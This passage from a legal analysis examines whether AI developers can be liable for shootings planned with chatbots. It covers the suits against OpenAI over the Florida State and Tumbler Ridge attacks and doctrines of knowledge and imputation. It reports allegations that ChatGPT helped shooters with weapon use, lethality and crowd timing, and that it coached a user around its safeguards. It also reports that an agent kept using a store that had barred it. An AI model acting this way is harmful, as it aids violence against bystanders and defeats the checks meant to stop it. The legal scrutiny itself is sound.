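| *Atchley* (2022) | Medicine and medical equipment | A militia controlled the ministry buying the goods | Yes, through the ministry | Yes, bribes and free goods | Claims allowed, then sent back for reconsideration in 2024 |
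| *Ashley* (2025) | Banking | Terrorists commonly used such fraud and laundering schemes | The banks served the schemes, not the attackers | No, the court saw routine banking | Banks won |
| *Salesforce* (2023) | Business software | Backpage was a hub for sex trafficking | Yes with Backpage, but not with the trafficker | Yes, customised software and support | Claim allowed |
| *Raanan* (2025) | Cryptocurrency exchange | Hamas was using the exchange | Yes, through accounts | Yes, deliberate avoidance of legal checks | Claim allowed |
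| Second Binance ruling (2026) | Cryptocurrency exchange | Terrorist groups were using the exchange | Yes, through accounts | Not enough to show culpable involvement | Binance won |

Suppliers have usually won when they offered everyone the same thing and knew only that some customers would misuse it. The danger of the product has mattered less than one might expect, since gun makers won as easily as social networks. Plaintiffs have done better when a supplier dealt with the wrongdoer, or with an organisation closely connected to the wrongdoing, and provided something ordinary customers did not get. Bribes, custom software and checks deliberately left out suggest that the supplier made a choice about that particular customer.

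Cisco is the clearest exception. It allegedly had the closest relationship with a wrongdoer of any company in the table, but it won because of the statutes the plaintiffs sued under. The Binance rulings are a less certain exception. An exchange that skips checks for everyone is treating terrorists like its other customers, so a judge can call this ordinary service. But a judge can also see it as a failure to do what the law requires of any exchange, especially if the company knew who would benefit.

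None of these decisions settles whether a supplier is liable for giving ordinary service to a customer it knows is about to commit a particular serious crime. Under Thomas's rule in *Cox*, the supplier of a service with many lawful uses would not be liable if the wrong were copyright infringement. Sotomayor's gun example suggests it could be liable under the common law if the wrong were a shooting. Kagan's reasoning in the gun makers' case allows for that result, because Mexico failed to identify the particular sales the companies had helped with.

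## The lawsuits over the Florida State and Tumbler Ridge shootings

Two mass shootings, one in Florida and one in British Columbia, have led to dozens of civil suits against OpenAI. No judge has yet ruled on whether the company is liable for either attack. Most of what the public knows about the attackers' chats comes from the plaintiffs' allegations, press reports and OpenAI's replies.

The two sets of suits differ most in what OpenAI's employees allegedly knew. The Florida State complaints allege that ChatGPT never passed the conversations to a human reviewer, whereas OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the attack.

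### Florida State University

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and seriously wounded five others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Police shot and detained Phoenix Ikner, a student, whom the suits name as the gunman. One of the dead was Tiru Chabba, a regional vice president of Aramark, which ran the campus food services. His widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court on 10 May 2026.

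Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) describes hundreds of chats over several months. ChatGPT allegedly helped Ikner with homework, exercise and dating, and he told it that he was lonely and depressed and had been bullied. He also asked about suicide, political violence and earlier school shootings. Joshi says ChatGPT identified guns and ammunition from his photographs, explained how to operate the guns, discussed how deadly certain shots would be, estimated how many victims would attract national coverage, and told him when the student union was busiest. On the day of the attack, he allegedly asked what would happen after a shooting at his university and what would happen to the shooter, and ChatGPT answered both questions.

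Joshi says that Ikner's questions taken together would have alerted "any thinking human", and that OpenAI "should have realized" where they were leading. She argues that either ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots" or OpenAI never designed it to do so. She does not claim that anyone at OpenAI understood what Ikner was planning. She alleges carelessness, and she chose her claims accordingly.

The complaint has eight counts. Six are against OpenAI alone: negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for a defective design, negligent design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment. The battery count names only Ikner, and the wrongful death count names everyone. Joshi does not claim aiding and abetting, although she says that ChatGPT's part in the discussions amounted to "co-conspiring" with Ikner. She may have left it out because she would have had to allege that OpenAI actually knew of the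 plan, and chats that no employee had read would be weak evidence of that. Florida law is a less likely reason, because it would not necessarily have prevented the claim. Judge Conway allowed one against Google in *Garcia*.

Joshi also answers the Section 230 defence in advance. She first argues that ChatGPT performs "reasoning and analysis" for its users and is not a "passive repository" of what other people post. That describes ChatGPT fairly, but the courts' test does not depend on whether a service is passive. Google won the case over fraudulent locksmiths on its map, though the map was hardly passive. Her second argument is that OpenAI is responsible for creating and developing the information it uses to train the chatbot. This is closer to the wording of the statute, but outsiders wrote most of the training text, and she is not suing over it. She would do better to argue that OpenAI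 is partly responsible for the answers Ikner received, and a judge may well read her complaint that way.

Her account of causation also has gaps. She alleges at length that OpenAI rushed its safety tests, and quotes its admission that some expert testers had felt a GPT-4o update was "slightly off" before its release. But OpenAI released that update on 25 April 2025, eight days after the shooting, so it cannot have affected Ikner, though it may show how the company made decisions. She also alleges that just before the attack he asked ChatGPT how to operate a shotgun, but the shotgun did not fire, and he used a handgun instead. That advice therefore matters less to her case than what ChatGPT allegedly told him about the handgun and the student union.

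Elizabeth Mall, a bystander who survived being shot, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026. Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) focuses more on how OpenAI built ChatGPT. It describes the chatbot's tendency to flatter, its personality, its memory of earlier chats and its system for alerting human reviewers as design features that engineers can adjust. This helps Mall argue that she is suing over a defective product rather than words.

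Mall also quotes OpenAI's statement that when users are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team, which may refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI published that statement in August 2025, four months after the shooting, so it alone doesn't show what the company was doing in April. Mall also says that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT, which is more than she needs to claim. He already had guns and knew the campus. Joshi claims only that OpenAI's conduct was a "substantial factor" in her husband's death, which is easier to prove.

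According to Law360, OpenAI has moved to dismiss one woman's suit over the shooting, arguing partly that it could not have known what the gunman planned. OpenAI can win this point early only if the alleged questions, even read together, would not have put a reasonable company on notice.

### Florida's own suit

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) says that because of the defendants' misrepresentations and carelessness, mass shooters "have been aided and abetted in deadly rampages". But the state describes the suit as a case under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and the law of public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. It wants the court to stop the alleged practices and hold Altman personally liable.

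The state can try to prove deception without showing that OpenAI knew about Ikner or any other attacker. It is comparing what OpenAI advertised about ChatGPT's safety and reliability with how the chatbot allegedly behaved. Section 230 is a weak defence to the deception claim because OpenAI wrote its own advertisements. It is a stronger defence to the nuisance claim if that claim depends on what ChatGPT told particular users.

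The attorney general, James Uthmeier, says in the civil complaint that he is bringing no federal claims, which should make it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. He has also opened a criminal investigation.

### The account OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Dozens more were injured.

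OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after she repeatedly described scenes of gun violence. Employees discussed whether to contact the police, but the company decided not to. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes these details to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI says she later opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. In a letter to the town last spring, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the banned account.

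The plaintiffs describe the decision more harshly. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that filed the first seven suits, says OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". The firm alleges that a specialised safety team concluded that the user posed a credible and specific threat to real people and urged the company's leaders to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). It also alleges that the leaders overruled the team, and that the company again did nothing when she continued the same conversations on her second account.

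Later suits allege that some of those leaders were officials responsible for OpenAI's public relations, including its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, and that they overrode the safety team, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Proving this would greatly strengthen the plaintiffs' negligence claims, because it would show that the company's own experts recognised the danger and recommended an obvious precaution. It would do less for a claim of aiding and abetting, because keeping quiet to protect the company's reputation is different from choosing to help a killer.

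### Who is suing over Tumbler Ridge, and for what

Edelson filed its seven suits on 29 April 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, on behalf of the families of people killed or injured. According to Edelson PC, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI and Altman of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter, and also bring claims for wrongful death, a defective product and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law. Thirty more suits followed in early September. The new plaintiffs, who include teachers and a principal, also allege that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, put the number of consumer-harm suits against the company at more than fifty.

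British Columbia has also sued. The Canadian Press describes the province's claim as negligence, while Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) attributes the aiding-and-abetting allegations to the victims and their families.

The suits concern both OpenAI's failure to call the police and ChatGPT's answers. The magazine Mother Jones published two articles on the chats in the autumn of 2026, the second of which relied on several unnamed sources. The magazine reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards, and had praised a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made and suggested improvements. If this is accurate, the plaintiffs can point to ChatGPT's advice as well as OpenAI's inaction. They would still have to connect the advice to the attack on 10 February, and the reports do not say that she used the device in it.

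### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canada. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the victims, police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot force them to testify. By mid-September the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes one motion's claim that the province's interest in the case "far outweighs California's generalized interest" in regulating companies based there.

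The argument about witnesses is reasonable, but it leaves out the most important ones. The people who reviewed the account and decided not to report it work for a company based in San Francisco. British Columbia's decision to join the plaintiffs also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the province's interests require a trial there.

OpenAI also disputes the claims themselves. It says it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively, and says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Bot Mutiny dates this motion to 7 December, but IT之家 reports that OpenAI filed it weeks earlier and a version with fewer redactions became public that day.

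The number of refusals makes it harder to portray ChatGPT as an eager accomplice. But it does not show how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered, and a few useful answers could matter more than hundreds of refusals. The number may also help the plaintiffs, because it suggests that OpenAI's software identified many of her requests as unsafe.

The plaintiffs claim that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that after several cautious answers, she complained about the new version and said she would switch to other AI tools. It says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This could be a good argument on causation if she got her most useful help elsewhere, but it would matter less if she had already got what she needed from ChatGPT.

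### Judge Corley's order on the chat logs

Much of this evidence was under seal until December 2026. OpenAI asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to seal the chats quoted in court papers, citing privacy, the continuing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that limits the disclosure of users' electronic communications. On 3 December, she refused to seal the chats as a whole.

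Corley held that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's right of access to court records. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the chats. The RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. OpenAI also had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT.

She did allow narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs themselves had requested, for conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives and other weapons. The two sides had 14 days to meet and propose how to file those passages under seal. She declined to redact passages with possible sexual content. She wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

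Corley ordered the release of the remaining material on 8 December. Her order lets outsiders compare both sides' accounts with more of the chats, but it does not decide whether the plaintiffs have described the chats fairly or whether OpenAI is liable. As of 8 December, no ruling on OpenAI's motions to dismiss had been reported.

### What each claim requires

The table compares the claims in these suits with aiding and abetting. The details vary by state. The third column gives the point OpenAI is likely to contest most strongly.

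| Claim | What OpenAI must have known | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Nothing specific, if a careful company would have foreseen the danger | Whether OpenAI owed a duty to strangers |
| Defective design (strict liability) | Nothing | Whether ChatGPT is a product, and whether a safer design would have prevented the harm |
| Failure to warn about a product | The risk, or enough that it should have known of it | Whether a warning would have changed anything |
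| Negligent entrustment | That this user was likely to be dangerous, or enough that it should have known | Whether giving someone access to a chatbot counts as entrusting them with a thing |
| Failure to warn about a person | That the person posed a serious threat | Whether OpenAI had a special relationship with the user or the victims |
| Aiding and abetting | The attacker's wrong and its own part in it | Proof of actual knowledge and substantial help |

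Under negligence law, people generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but they must take care not to create dangers themselves. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation* (1992), Florida's supreme court held that a person whose conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" owes a duty of care to those within it. Joshi's complaint uses similar language, alleging that ChatGPT created a "zone of danger". She also argues that OpenAI took on a duty to everyone by promising that its technology would benefit all of humanity. That argument is weaker, because a mission statement is not a promise to protect any particular person.

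Strict product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so OpenAI would not escape liability by proving that it had been careful. Joshi says ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect and that its dangers outweighed its benefits, which are two common tests for a defective design. She lists safer alternatives, including software that looks for dangerous intent across several chats and mandatory human review of high-risk conversations. She also has to show that ChatGPT is legally a product and that one of her alternatives would probably have stopped Ikner or led someone to stop him.

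Negligent entrustment usually involves a physical object, such as a car lent to a drunk driver. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's supreme court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to an intoxicated man who then shot his former girlfriend. Selling a rifle is usually lawful, and liability depends on what the seller knew or should have known about the buyer. Joshi argues that OpenAI could have suspended Ikner's account at any time and should have known from his chats that he was dangerous. OpenAI can reply that none of its staff met him, as a shop assistant would have, and that a chatbot is a service, not a physical object.

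The entrustment theory would fit Van Rootselaar's first account better, because OpenAI's staff had judged her use dangerous enough to ban her. But the company then withdrew her access, as it should under the law of entrustment, so the plaintiffs would have to show that it knew, or should have known, that she had come back. Edelson's summary of the April suits does not list this claim.

### Two duties to warn

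One kind of duty to warn requires a manufacturer to tell people about hidden dangers in its product. Joshi's failure-to-warn count relies on this duty, alleging that OpenAI never told the public that ChatGPT could validate a violent person's beliefs or help with a crime. This may be her weakest count, because a notice on the screen would hardly have deterred someone planning a massacre, and people at the student union would not have known from a general warning to stay away that day. She replies that a warning could have helped relatives, police or OpenAI to intervene earlier, but that would have required someone who had seen the warning and also knew what Ikner was asking.

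The other duty, to warn about a dangerous person, comes mainly from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student had told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her or her family, and he killed her. California's supreme court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The state legislature later limited this duty to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

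OpenAI's comparison with psychotherapists responds to this rule. It has some merit, because therapists are trained to assess danger and treat patients they know, whereas a developer sees text from millions of strangers. On the plaintiffs' account, the difference is smaller in the Tumbler Ridge case. They say a specialist team assessed this user, found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the police. But for the duty to apply, the team would also have had to know whom she was threatening, or the court would have to extend the duty to threats against a less definite group, such as the pupils of a school.

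Whether OpenAI had a duty to report Van Rootselaar also affects the aiding-and-abetting claims. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court said that failing to stop someone else's wrong rarely counts as assistance unless the law requires the defendant to act. If OpenAI had that duty, its failure to report her could be part of the help it allegedly gave her. Otherwise, the plaintiffs have to rely on what ChatGPT wrote and on OpenAI's decision to keep the service available.

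### Why plaintiffs combine the claims

The claims partly conflict, because a plaintiff who calls ChatGPT defective is alleging that it failed to detect danger, while one who accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting an attack is alleging that the company noticed the danger and helped anyway. Court rules allow plaintiffs to plead both, because they usually cannot see a company's internal messages until discovery. Aiding and abetting becomes more plausible if those messages show that employees knew of a plan, but negligence and product liability claims may survive if they show that nobody knew.

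A judge can also reject one claim without ending the case. A ruling that ChatGPT is not a product would defeat the strict liability counts but not the ordinary negligence claims. A ruling that OpenAI had no duty to strangers would not defeat the aiding-and-abetting claims, which are based on conscious help. Plaintiffs also have a financial reason to allege more than carelessness, because courts generally reserve punitive damages for especially blameworthy conduct. Joshi asks for them only in her gross negligence count, where she alleges conscious disregard for human life.

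### Whose law applies

JASTA, the federal terrorism statute, does not govern any of these suits because nobody has alleged that a designated foreign terrorist organisation was behind either attack. The statute also protects American nationals, not Canadian families. The courts will therefore have to apply state or provincial law.

Joshi and Mall are in federal court because they and OpenAI are from different states. Federal judges apply state law in such cases, and the law here is almost certainly Florida's, since the chats, the shooting and the injuries all happened there.

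The choice of law is harder for Tumbler Ridge. Corley could keep the suits in California and still apply British Columbia's law to some of them. The plaintiffs can argue for California law because OpenAI allegedly made its decisions there, and their claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law depends on that being true. OpenAI can argue for British Columbia's law because the shooter and the victims were there. Plaintiffs can sue for negligence in both places, but aiding and abetting may be harder to establish under Canadian law, where courts tend to ask whether the defendants acted together towards a common end.

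The choice of court could matter even more. If OpenAI succeeds in moving the litigation to British Columbia, it would lose its Section 230 and First Amendment defences, which a court there would not apply. But Canada's supreme court has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978, at a sum now worth less than half a million Canadian dollars, and British Columbia's wrongful death statute does not compensate families for grief. The move could therefore greatly reduce what OpenAI has to pay, even if the families win.

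## What a developer knows about its users' plans

The aiding-and-abetting claims over Tumbler Ridge will depend largely on what OpenAI knew. A company's knowledge of a danger can range from managers knowing that some customers are violent to an employee having read one customer's plan to shoot people at a station on Friday. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, to be liable for aiding and abetting, a developer must know something about both the help it is giving and the wrong the user is planning.

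### From general awareness to a particular plan

Every developer of a popular chatbot knows that some users will misuse it, but that knowledge is not enough to make the developer liable for aiding and abetting. Justice Thomas wrote in *Taamneh* that phone companies do not normally aid and abet drug deals arranged by phone, even if a conference-call feature made the deals easier. The gun makers won for much the same reason, since they knew only that some dealers were selling to traffickers.

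A developer may also know about a type of misuse without knowing who will attempt it. Suppose its testers find that the model will help plan a shooting if the user says he is writing a novel, and the company releases it anyway. The banks in *Ashley* allegedly had this kind of knowledge about terrorist fundraising, and they won. Judge Conway was more generous to the plaintiff in *Garcia*, perhaps because Google allegedly knew of the general danger and also supplied tailored services. The testers' findings would be much more useful in a negligence claim, because they show that the company could foresee the harm.

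An automated flag concerns a particular account, but it may still be weak evidence of what the user plans. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that the developer's software flags nine in ten of these users and one in ten thousand of the others. Among 100 million users, it would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Under the knowledge test that Mentzer describes, a helper must be aware that the result is practically certain. A single such flag falls far short of that, although repeated flags or a more accurate system could come closer.

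Judge Seeborg was more willing in *Bouck* to infer knowledge from an automated review, but the ads in that case were absurd on their face. By contrast, a conversation about a shooting may come from a novelist or a frightened student.

Once a human reviewer has read the chats and concluded that the user is dangerous, the company can no longer say that nobody knew. Still, that conclusion is a prediction, and the user may not have planned anything yet. A developer will also point out that the *Taamneh* plaintiffs could not identify a duty to remove such users. But a chatbot keeps writing answers for the user as long as his account stays open. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* argues that the Court was wrong to call even the social media companies' conduct passive.

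Knowledge of a particular planned attack is the strongest evidence. Thomas wrote that a helper need not know "all particulars" of the plan. In his example, someone who helps others break into a building at night can be liable for a fire they accidentally start with torches, even if he didn't know they would light any. Similarly, if a reviewer reads that the station attacker intends to strike on Friday, the developer cannot escape liability just because the attacker strikes on Thursday instead.

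Even this knowledge may not be enough to make the developer liable. Thomas did not want a communication provider to be liable just because it knew about criminal customers and let them stay. Courts still disagree about whether a helper must want the crime to succeed. The developer must also have the knowledge when it gives the help. If the chatbot wrote the station attacker's plan on Monday and a reviewer opened his chats on Wednesday, what the reviewer learned does not show that the developer knowingly helped on Monday. It matters only for what the chatbot does afterwards, or if the developer had a duty to warn someone.

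### Refusing to look

A court can treat a company that deliberately avoids the truth as if it knew. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, Pentalpha had copied a French rival's deep fryer. It bought its sample in Hong Kong, where the fryer carried no American patent markings, and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness, which means ignoring a substantial risk, is not enough.

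Mentzer treats wilful blindness as one way to prove that a helper acted knowingly, and quotes an appeals court's description of it as "a conscious course of deliberate ignorance". *Backun*, the case about stolen goods, supports a similar rule that a seller whose customer has told him what the goods are for cannot ignore that purpose and say he only made a sale.

Suppose the station attacker's chats trigger an alert that quotes his plan, and a manager tells staff not to open it because anything they read could come out in court. If the manager knows such alerts are usually right, this is close to what Pentalpha did. A developer that never reads chats, perhaps to protect its users' privacy, can be almost sure that someone among its hundreds of millions of users is planning a murder, but it has no belief about this particular man, so it is not wilfully blind to his plan. Ignoring one flag from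 the inaccurate system described above is not wilful blindness either, because the chance that the flag is right is below one in a hundred, though a jury might call it careless or even reckless.

It is harder to classify a company that switches off an accurate alarm because the alarm keeps finding real attackers. The company deliberately avoided learning about attackers, but did so before this one arrived. Judge Koeltl's ruling on Binance gives plaintiffs some support, since he let a claim proceed on allegations that the exchange had deliberately avoided checks. But those plaintiffs also alleged that Binance knew Hamas was a customer, which is more specific than knowing that more attackers will come.

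### Can a company know what its model "understood"?

In the station case, perhaps nobody at the developer read anything. Yet the chatbot's answers may fit the attacker's purpose so closely that a human who wrote them must have known that purpose. The attacker may have typed that he wanted to kill as many people as possible and received a plan that put him where the crowd had the fewest exits. Many models also generate working notes before they answer, and these might contain an explicit statement that the user is planning a shooting.

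The victims could then turn to agency law, the body of rules on people who act for others. A company has no mind, so courts impute to it what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, generally even if the employees never tell their managers. If the developer paid people to type the answers and one of them knowingly wrote the attacker's plan, courts would treat the company as knowing what he knew. The victims would argue that the developer should not be able to avoid that knowledge by having a model do the job instead.

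Gervais and Nay (2026) make this argument most fully in *The Phantom Agent*. They think whether a model is a legal person is a separate question from whether the law should attribute its conduct to someone. They oppose legal personhood for AI, but point out that courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds either. American statutes also recognise contracts made by "electronic agents", even if no human reviewed the terms.

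Gervais and Nay support the argument with experiments on AI agents. In one, they told an agent to build a small web server and introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. Over fifty trials, the agent changed its methods but never its goal. They note that courts infer purpose from similar persistence in people. But persistence is poor evidence of knowledge, since a system can persist in its own task without representing anything about what the customer will do with the result.

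The comparison with contracts is also weaker than it looks. Contract law goes by outward signs of agreement because the other side relies on them, so a company that lets software make its deals has to honour those deals. Aiding and abetting assigns blame for another person's crime, and a rule that protects a trading partner's expectations does not show that anyone chose to help with that crime. Gervais and Nay themselves explain that intent serves different purposes in different areas of law.

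One of defendants' two main objections is that a model is not a legal person. According to the American Law Institute's summary, agency law treats an agent as a person and a computer program as its user's instrument. Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may carry out a given act without any such human.

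The other objection is that no human read the exchange. Imputation attributes an employee's knowledge to the company, but here no employee had that knowledge. Nobody at the developer decided whether to help this attacker. The victims can reply that the company decided in advance, when it trained the model on which requests to refuse. But that decision was about kinds of requests, so it shows only that the company knew about a type of misuse.

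These objections probably defeat imputation under present law, at least for aiding and abetting. The victims have a better argument if the developer uses separate software to make decisions that a reviewer would otherwise make. If company policy treats a certain classification as a finding that a user is planning an attack, and staff rely on it every day to ban accounts, the company could hardly say that the same finding meant nothing in this case. Seeborg's reasoning about Meta's automated ad review fits that situation better than it fits a chatbot's ordinary answers. The chat logs are still useful in a negligence claim, where they show what a reviewer would have found.

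### The Ninth Circuit's ruling on AI agents

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a related question in a case about Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an assistant that can look for products on a user's behalf. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. The assistant used the store anyway, and Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

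According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The Ninth Circuit read "whoever" to mean a person and held that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that it was therefore "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". The judges lifted an order that had barred the assistant from Amazon's site, and on 10 September the court left their ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

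A chatbot developer can cite this ruling against imputation, since a tool has no knowledge to pass on to its owner. But the judges were interpreting one word in a statute that also carries criminal penalties, and they read it narrowly, partly because Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution. Aiding and abetting is a tort claim, and the judges said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions "in other contexts, including tort claims" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

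The ruling also depended on how Perplexity built its product. Ropes & Gray warn that the result might differ for an agent that contacts another company's servers directly. A chatbot's answers usually come straight from servers that its developer runs or rents, which involves the developer more directly in the exchange than Perplexity was with Amazon. The developer could still say that the attacker used the tool to write his own plan. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman observes that a software provider may become the legally relevant actor if it does enough to facilitate its users' activities, but nobody has defined how much is enough. Calling the model a tool therefore helps the developer on the question of knowledge, but leaves open whether the developer or the attacker used the tool to produce the plan.

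### Adding together what employees know

Sometimes several employees each know only some of the relevant facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), federal law required the bank to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing over several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, even if no single employee knew everything. The First Circuit upheld the conviction, reasoning that large companies divide work among their employees and should not escape liability because knowledge is divided as well.

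A chatbot developer divides its work in a similar way. One employee might know that the station attacker's account had triggered an alert about guns. Another, handling a billing complaint, might know his name and where he lives. A third might have seen him ask about police patrols. None of them knows he is planning an attack, but together they have most of the evidence.

Critics think the collective knowledge doctrine is unfair or unnecessary. *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, 1997) argues that *Bank of New England* is really a case about wilful blindness, because the court also relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected the doctrine for fraud claims under the False Claims Act. It set aside a verdict because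 the jury could have pooled innocent employees' knowledge to find that the company knew its claims for payment were false.

That criticism is especially strong for aiding and abetting. Adding up facts can show what information a company had, but three employees who each saw something harmless have not consciously taken part in a shooting. The bank was also convicted of failing to do something the law specifically required, whereas a developer may have had no duty to combine the facts. Pooled knowledge would help the victims more in a negligence claim, where they could argue that a careful company would have given all three facts to one reviewer. Adding the model's supposed knowledge to the employees' would be even harder to justify, because it would combine two disputed doctrines.

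### Judging AI by objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do, so laws that depend on intention could let companies escape liability by using AI. Where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a person, they would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. If necessary, they would also presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

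Ayres and Balkin justify a lower standard for software mainly by arguing that subjective standards exist to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required some proof of a speaker's state of mind to punish online threats, because people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of prosecution. A program has no such fear, but its developer does and might make the model refuse lawful requests. Ayres and Balkin answer that protecting listeners instead of speakers does not usually change the standard, since a deliberate libel of a public figure is unprotected even if people want to hear it. That example shows that listeners' rights do not raise the standard, but not why replacing a human speaker with software should lower it.

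The proposal works well for negligence, which already judges people by what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin compare a model that invents a crime and attributes it to someone to a defectively designed product instead of a careless journalist. They would expect its designers to choose training material carefully, test for and filter dangerous output, and keep updating the system as problems appear. In the station case, a court could ask whether the developer had tested whether its model would help with attacks and had responded sensibly to alerts. The victims would not have to prove that anyone knew about the attacker.

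Aiding and abetting is different because knowledge is part of what makes the conduct wrong. If a court replaced the knowledge requirement with a reasonableness standard, a developer could be liable for consciously joining in a murder because it had tested its software badly. Victims would in effect have a second negligence claim under a more serious name. *Taamneh* leaves little room for that, and JASTA expressly requires a defendant to act "knowingly". Presuming that the program intended the foreseeable results would not solve the problem either, since a court would still have to attribute the program's fictional intention to the company. A legislature could create such a rule, but judges would struggle to find it in existing law.

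### When a banned user returns

If a reviewer reads the station attacker's plan in June and bans his account, the company still knows in July that a man with that name was planning an attack. But if he opens a second account under another name, the victims must also show that the company knew it was helping the same man. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits face this problem, because OpenAI had banned the attacker's first account months before the shooting.

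The answer depends mostly on what connected the two accounts. If an employee noticed the same payment card and left the new account open, the company's earlier knowledge would apply almost completely to the new account. If software matched the accounts but nobody saw the result, the victims would face the same difficulty as with any other automated flag, although a matching card is much more reliable than a guess about someone's intentions. If he used a new email address, phone and card, the company probably did not know who he was. Justice Sotomayor made a similar point in *Cox*, where the provider knew which connection was used for piracy but not who used it.

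Imputation may not help the victims here, because a chatbot usually has no access to conversations from a different account. Even a court that accepted imputation might find that the model had no information about the earlier plan when it answered the user in July. If he revealed his purpose again, the new conversation would matter more than the old one, and a company that connected the two would find it much harder to dismiss the plan as fiction.

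The ban proves that someone took the danger seriously, but it is also evidence to a jury that the company did not want to take part in the attack, much as Cox's warnings and suspensions counted in its favour. That evidence would be much weaker if employees knew that banned users could return within minutes and chose not to check. To prove wilful blindness, the victims would still have to show that those employees thought it highly probable that this man had come back. In a negligence claim, they would need to show only that a careful company would have checked.

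## When a model's help is substantial

A developer that knows about a planned attack is liable for aiding and abetting only if it also gives the attacker substantial help. Courts assess that help with the six Halberstam factors, which come from a case about a burglar's bookkeeper. Some of these factors apply easily to a chatbot, but others were plainly meant for people.

### The six factors applied to a chatbot

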